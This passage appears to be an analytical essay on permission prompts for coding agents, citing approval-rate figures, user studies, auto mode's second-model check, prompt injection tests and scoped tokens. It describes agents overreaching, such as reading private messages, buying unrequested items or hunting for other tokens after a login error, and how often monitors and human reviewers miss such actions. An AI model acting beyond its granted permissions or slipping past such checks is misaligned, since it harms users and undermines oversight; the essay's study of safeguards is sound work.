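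The labels also don't have to be exact. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the label values with random numbers kept most of the benefit. But a model that responds to labels will also respond to wrong ones, so a developer shouldn't let outside tool providers write their own labels.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Coding agents commonly ask before they run a command, which lets users reject an agent's bad choices. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

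The figure on its own doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may have been proper. Suppose a share d of requests is improper, users catch a share c of those, and they approve everything else. The approval rate is then

1 − d × c.

A 93% approval rate could mean that 7% of requests were improper and users caught them all, or that 14% were improper and users caught half. If only 1% of requests are improper, even perfect reviewers will approve 99%. To measure users' attention, researchers need requests they know are improper.

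Anthropic later ran such a test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, which had risen to 97% by then.

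The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so developers at work are probably more careful. The drop over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because people who rush through prompts reach their fiftieth sooner. Still, 13.6% would be reassuring only if ordinary users were very different from the testers.

Users pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of the requests. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command and usually contains more to disagree with. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

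### User studies of permission choices

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

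Participants' stated limits were sensible but had gaps. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access, but only 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. Read-only access made 98.1% more comfortable, although an agent with read-only access can still leak data.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether rules that users set in advance work better than constant prompts. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions a language model had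 flagged. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model, which asked the user about some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
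| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The participants who set their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. They felt as much in control as the other participants did. In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but users approved nearly half of them. An automatic check that refers doubtful cases to a person therefore still depends on that person to refuse them.

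Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and most people were happy with it. When that action is excluded, users still approved 60.7% of the prompts under their own rules and 32.4% when they decided every time. Yan can't say why the gap is so large. The rules were also very coarse, and the money wasn't real. Some participants joined later and were all put in the third group, although the result was similar without them.

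A system could also predict each user's choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share, then trained a system that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or about one error in seven. Even a correct prediction can repeat a user's mistake, because participants often granted more or less than they needed to. A single default for everyone wouldn't work well either. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, notes that few requests got the same answer from everybody and that one person may share their location for one purpose but not another.

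Grouping permissions reduces the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with four kinds of simulated user. One always chose "always allow", one always chose "allow once", one gave lasting approval only for reading, and the fourth was played by a language model. The language model had to confirm about a quarter as often when MiniScope's solver grouped the calls by scope as when it had to approve each method separately. The user who always chose "always allow" saw only a few prompts, after which the agent had every permission it had requested. The simulation estimates how many prompts people would see, but not how carefully they would read them, because simulated users don't get tired.

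### Better models and automatic approval, or enforced scopes

The case for relying on models is stronger than it was a year ago. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made very few over-privileged choices, and newer models may do better. Models are also getting harder to hijack. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running in auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second model. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves a command.

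Auto mode also did far better than people on the planted commands, blocking 937 of 1,053 (89.0%). The human testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to just 89.6% and required a prompt for each command. For ordinary work, replacing routine prompts with an automatic check looks like a clear improvement.

But 110 dangerous commands got past both. If the check misses each such command independently with a probability of 11%, an agent that attempts six has about an even chance of running at least one. The check did worse on real actions that went further than the user wanted. Anthropic reported in March that it missed 17% of 52 such actions, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In these misses, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the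 action as approved by the user. The check is meant to stop an agent from, for example, searching the machine for other tokens after a login error.

A scope doesn't have this kind of error rate, because the service refuses a forbidden action however many times the agent tries it. Scopes also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, which auto mode doesn't, because a thief has no reason to use Claude Code. An automatic check can still catch a foolish use of a permitted action, and it can help where a service such as Railway offers no scope narrow enough.

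It makes sense to use scopes to block whatever the agent never needs, and an automatic check for the remaining decisions. People can then review a few important actions instead of hundreds of commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's own test suggests that this will work poorly for someone who has just approved 50 routine commands, though it is reasonable advice for someone who makes one such change a week.
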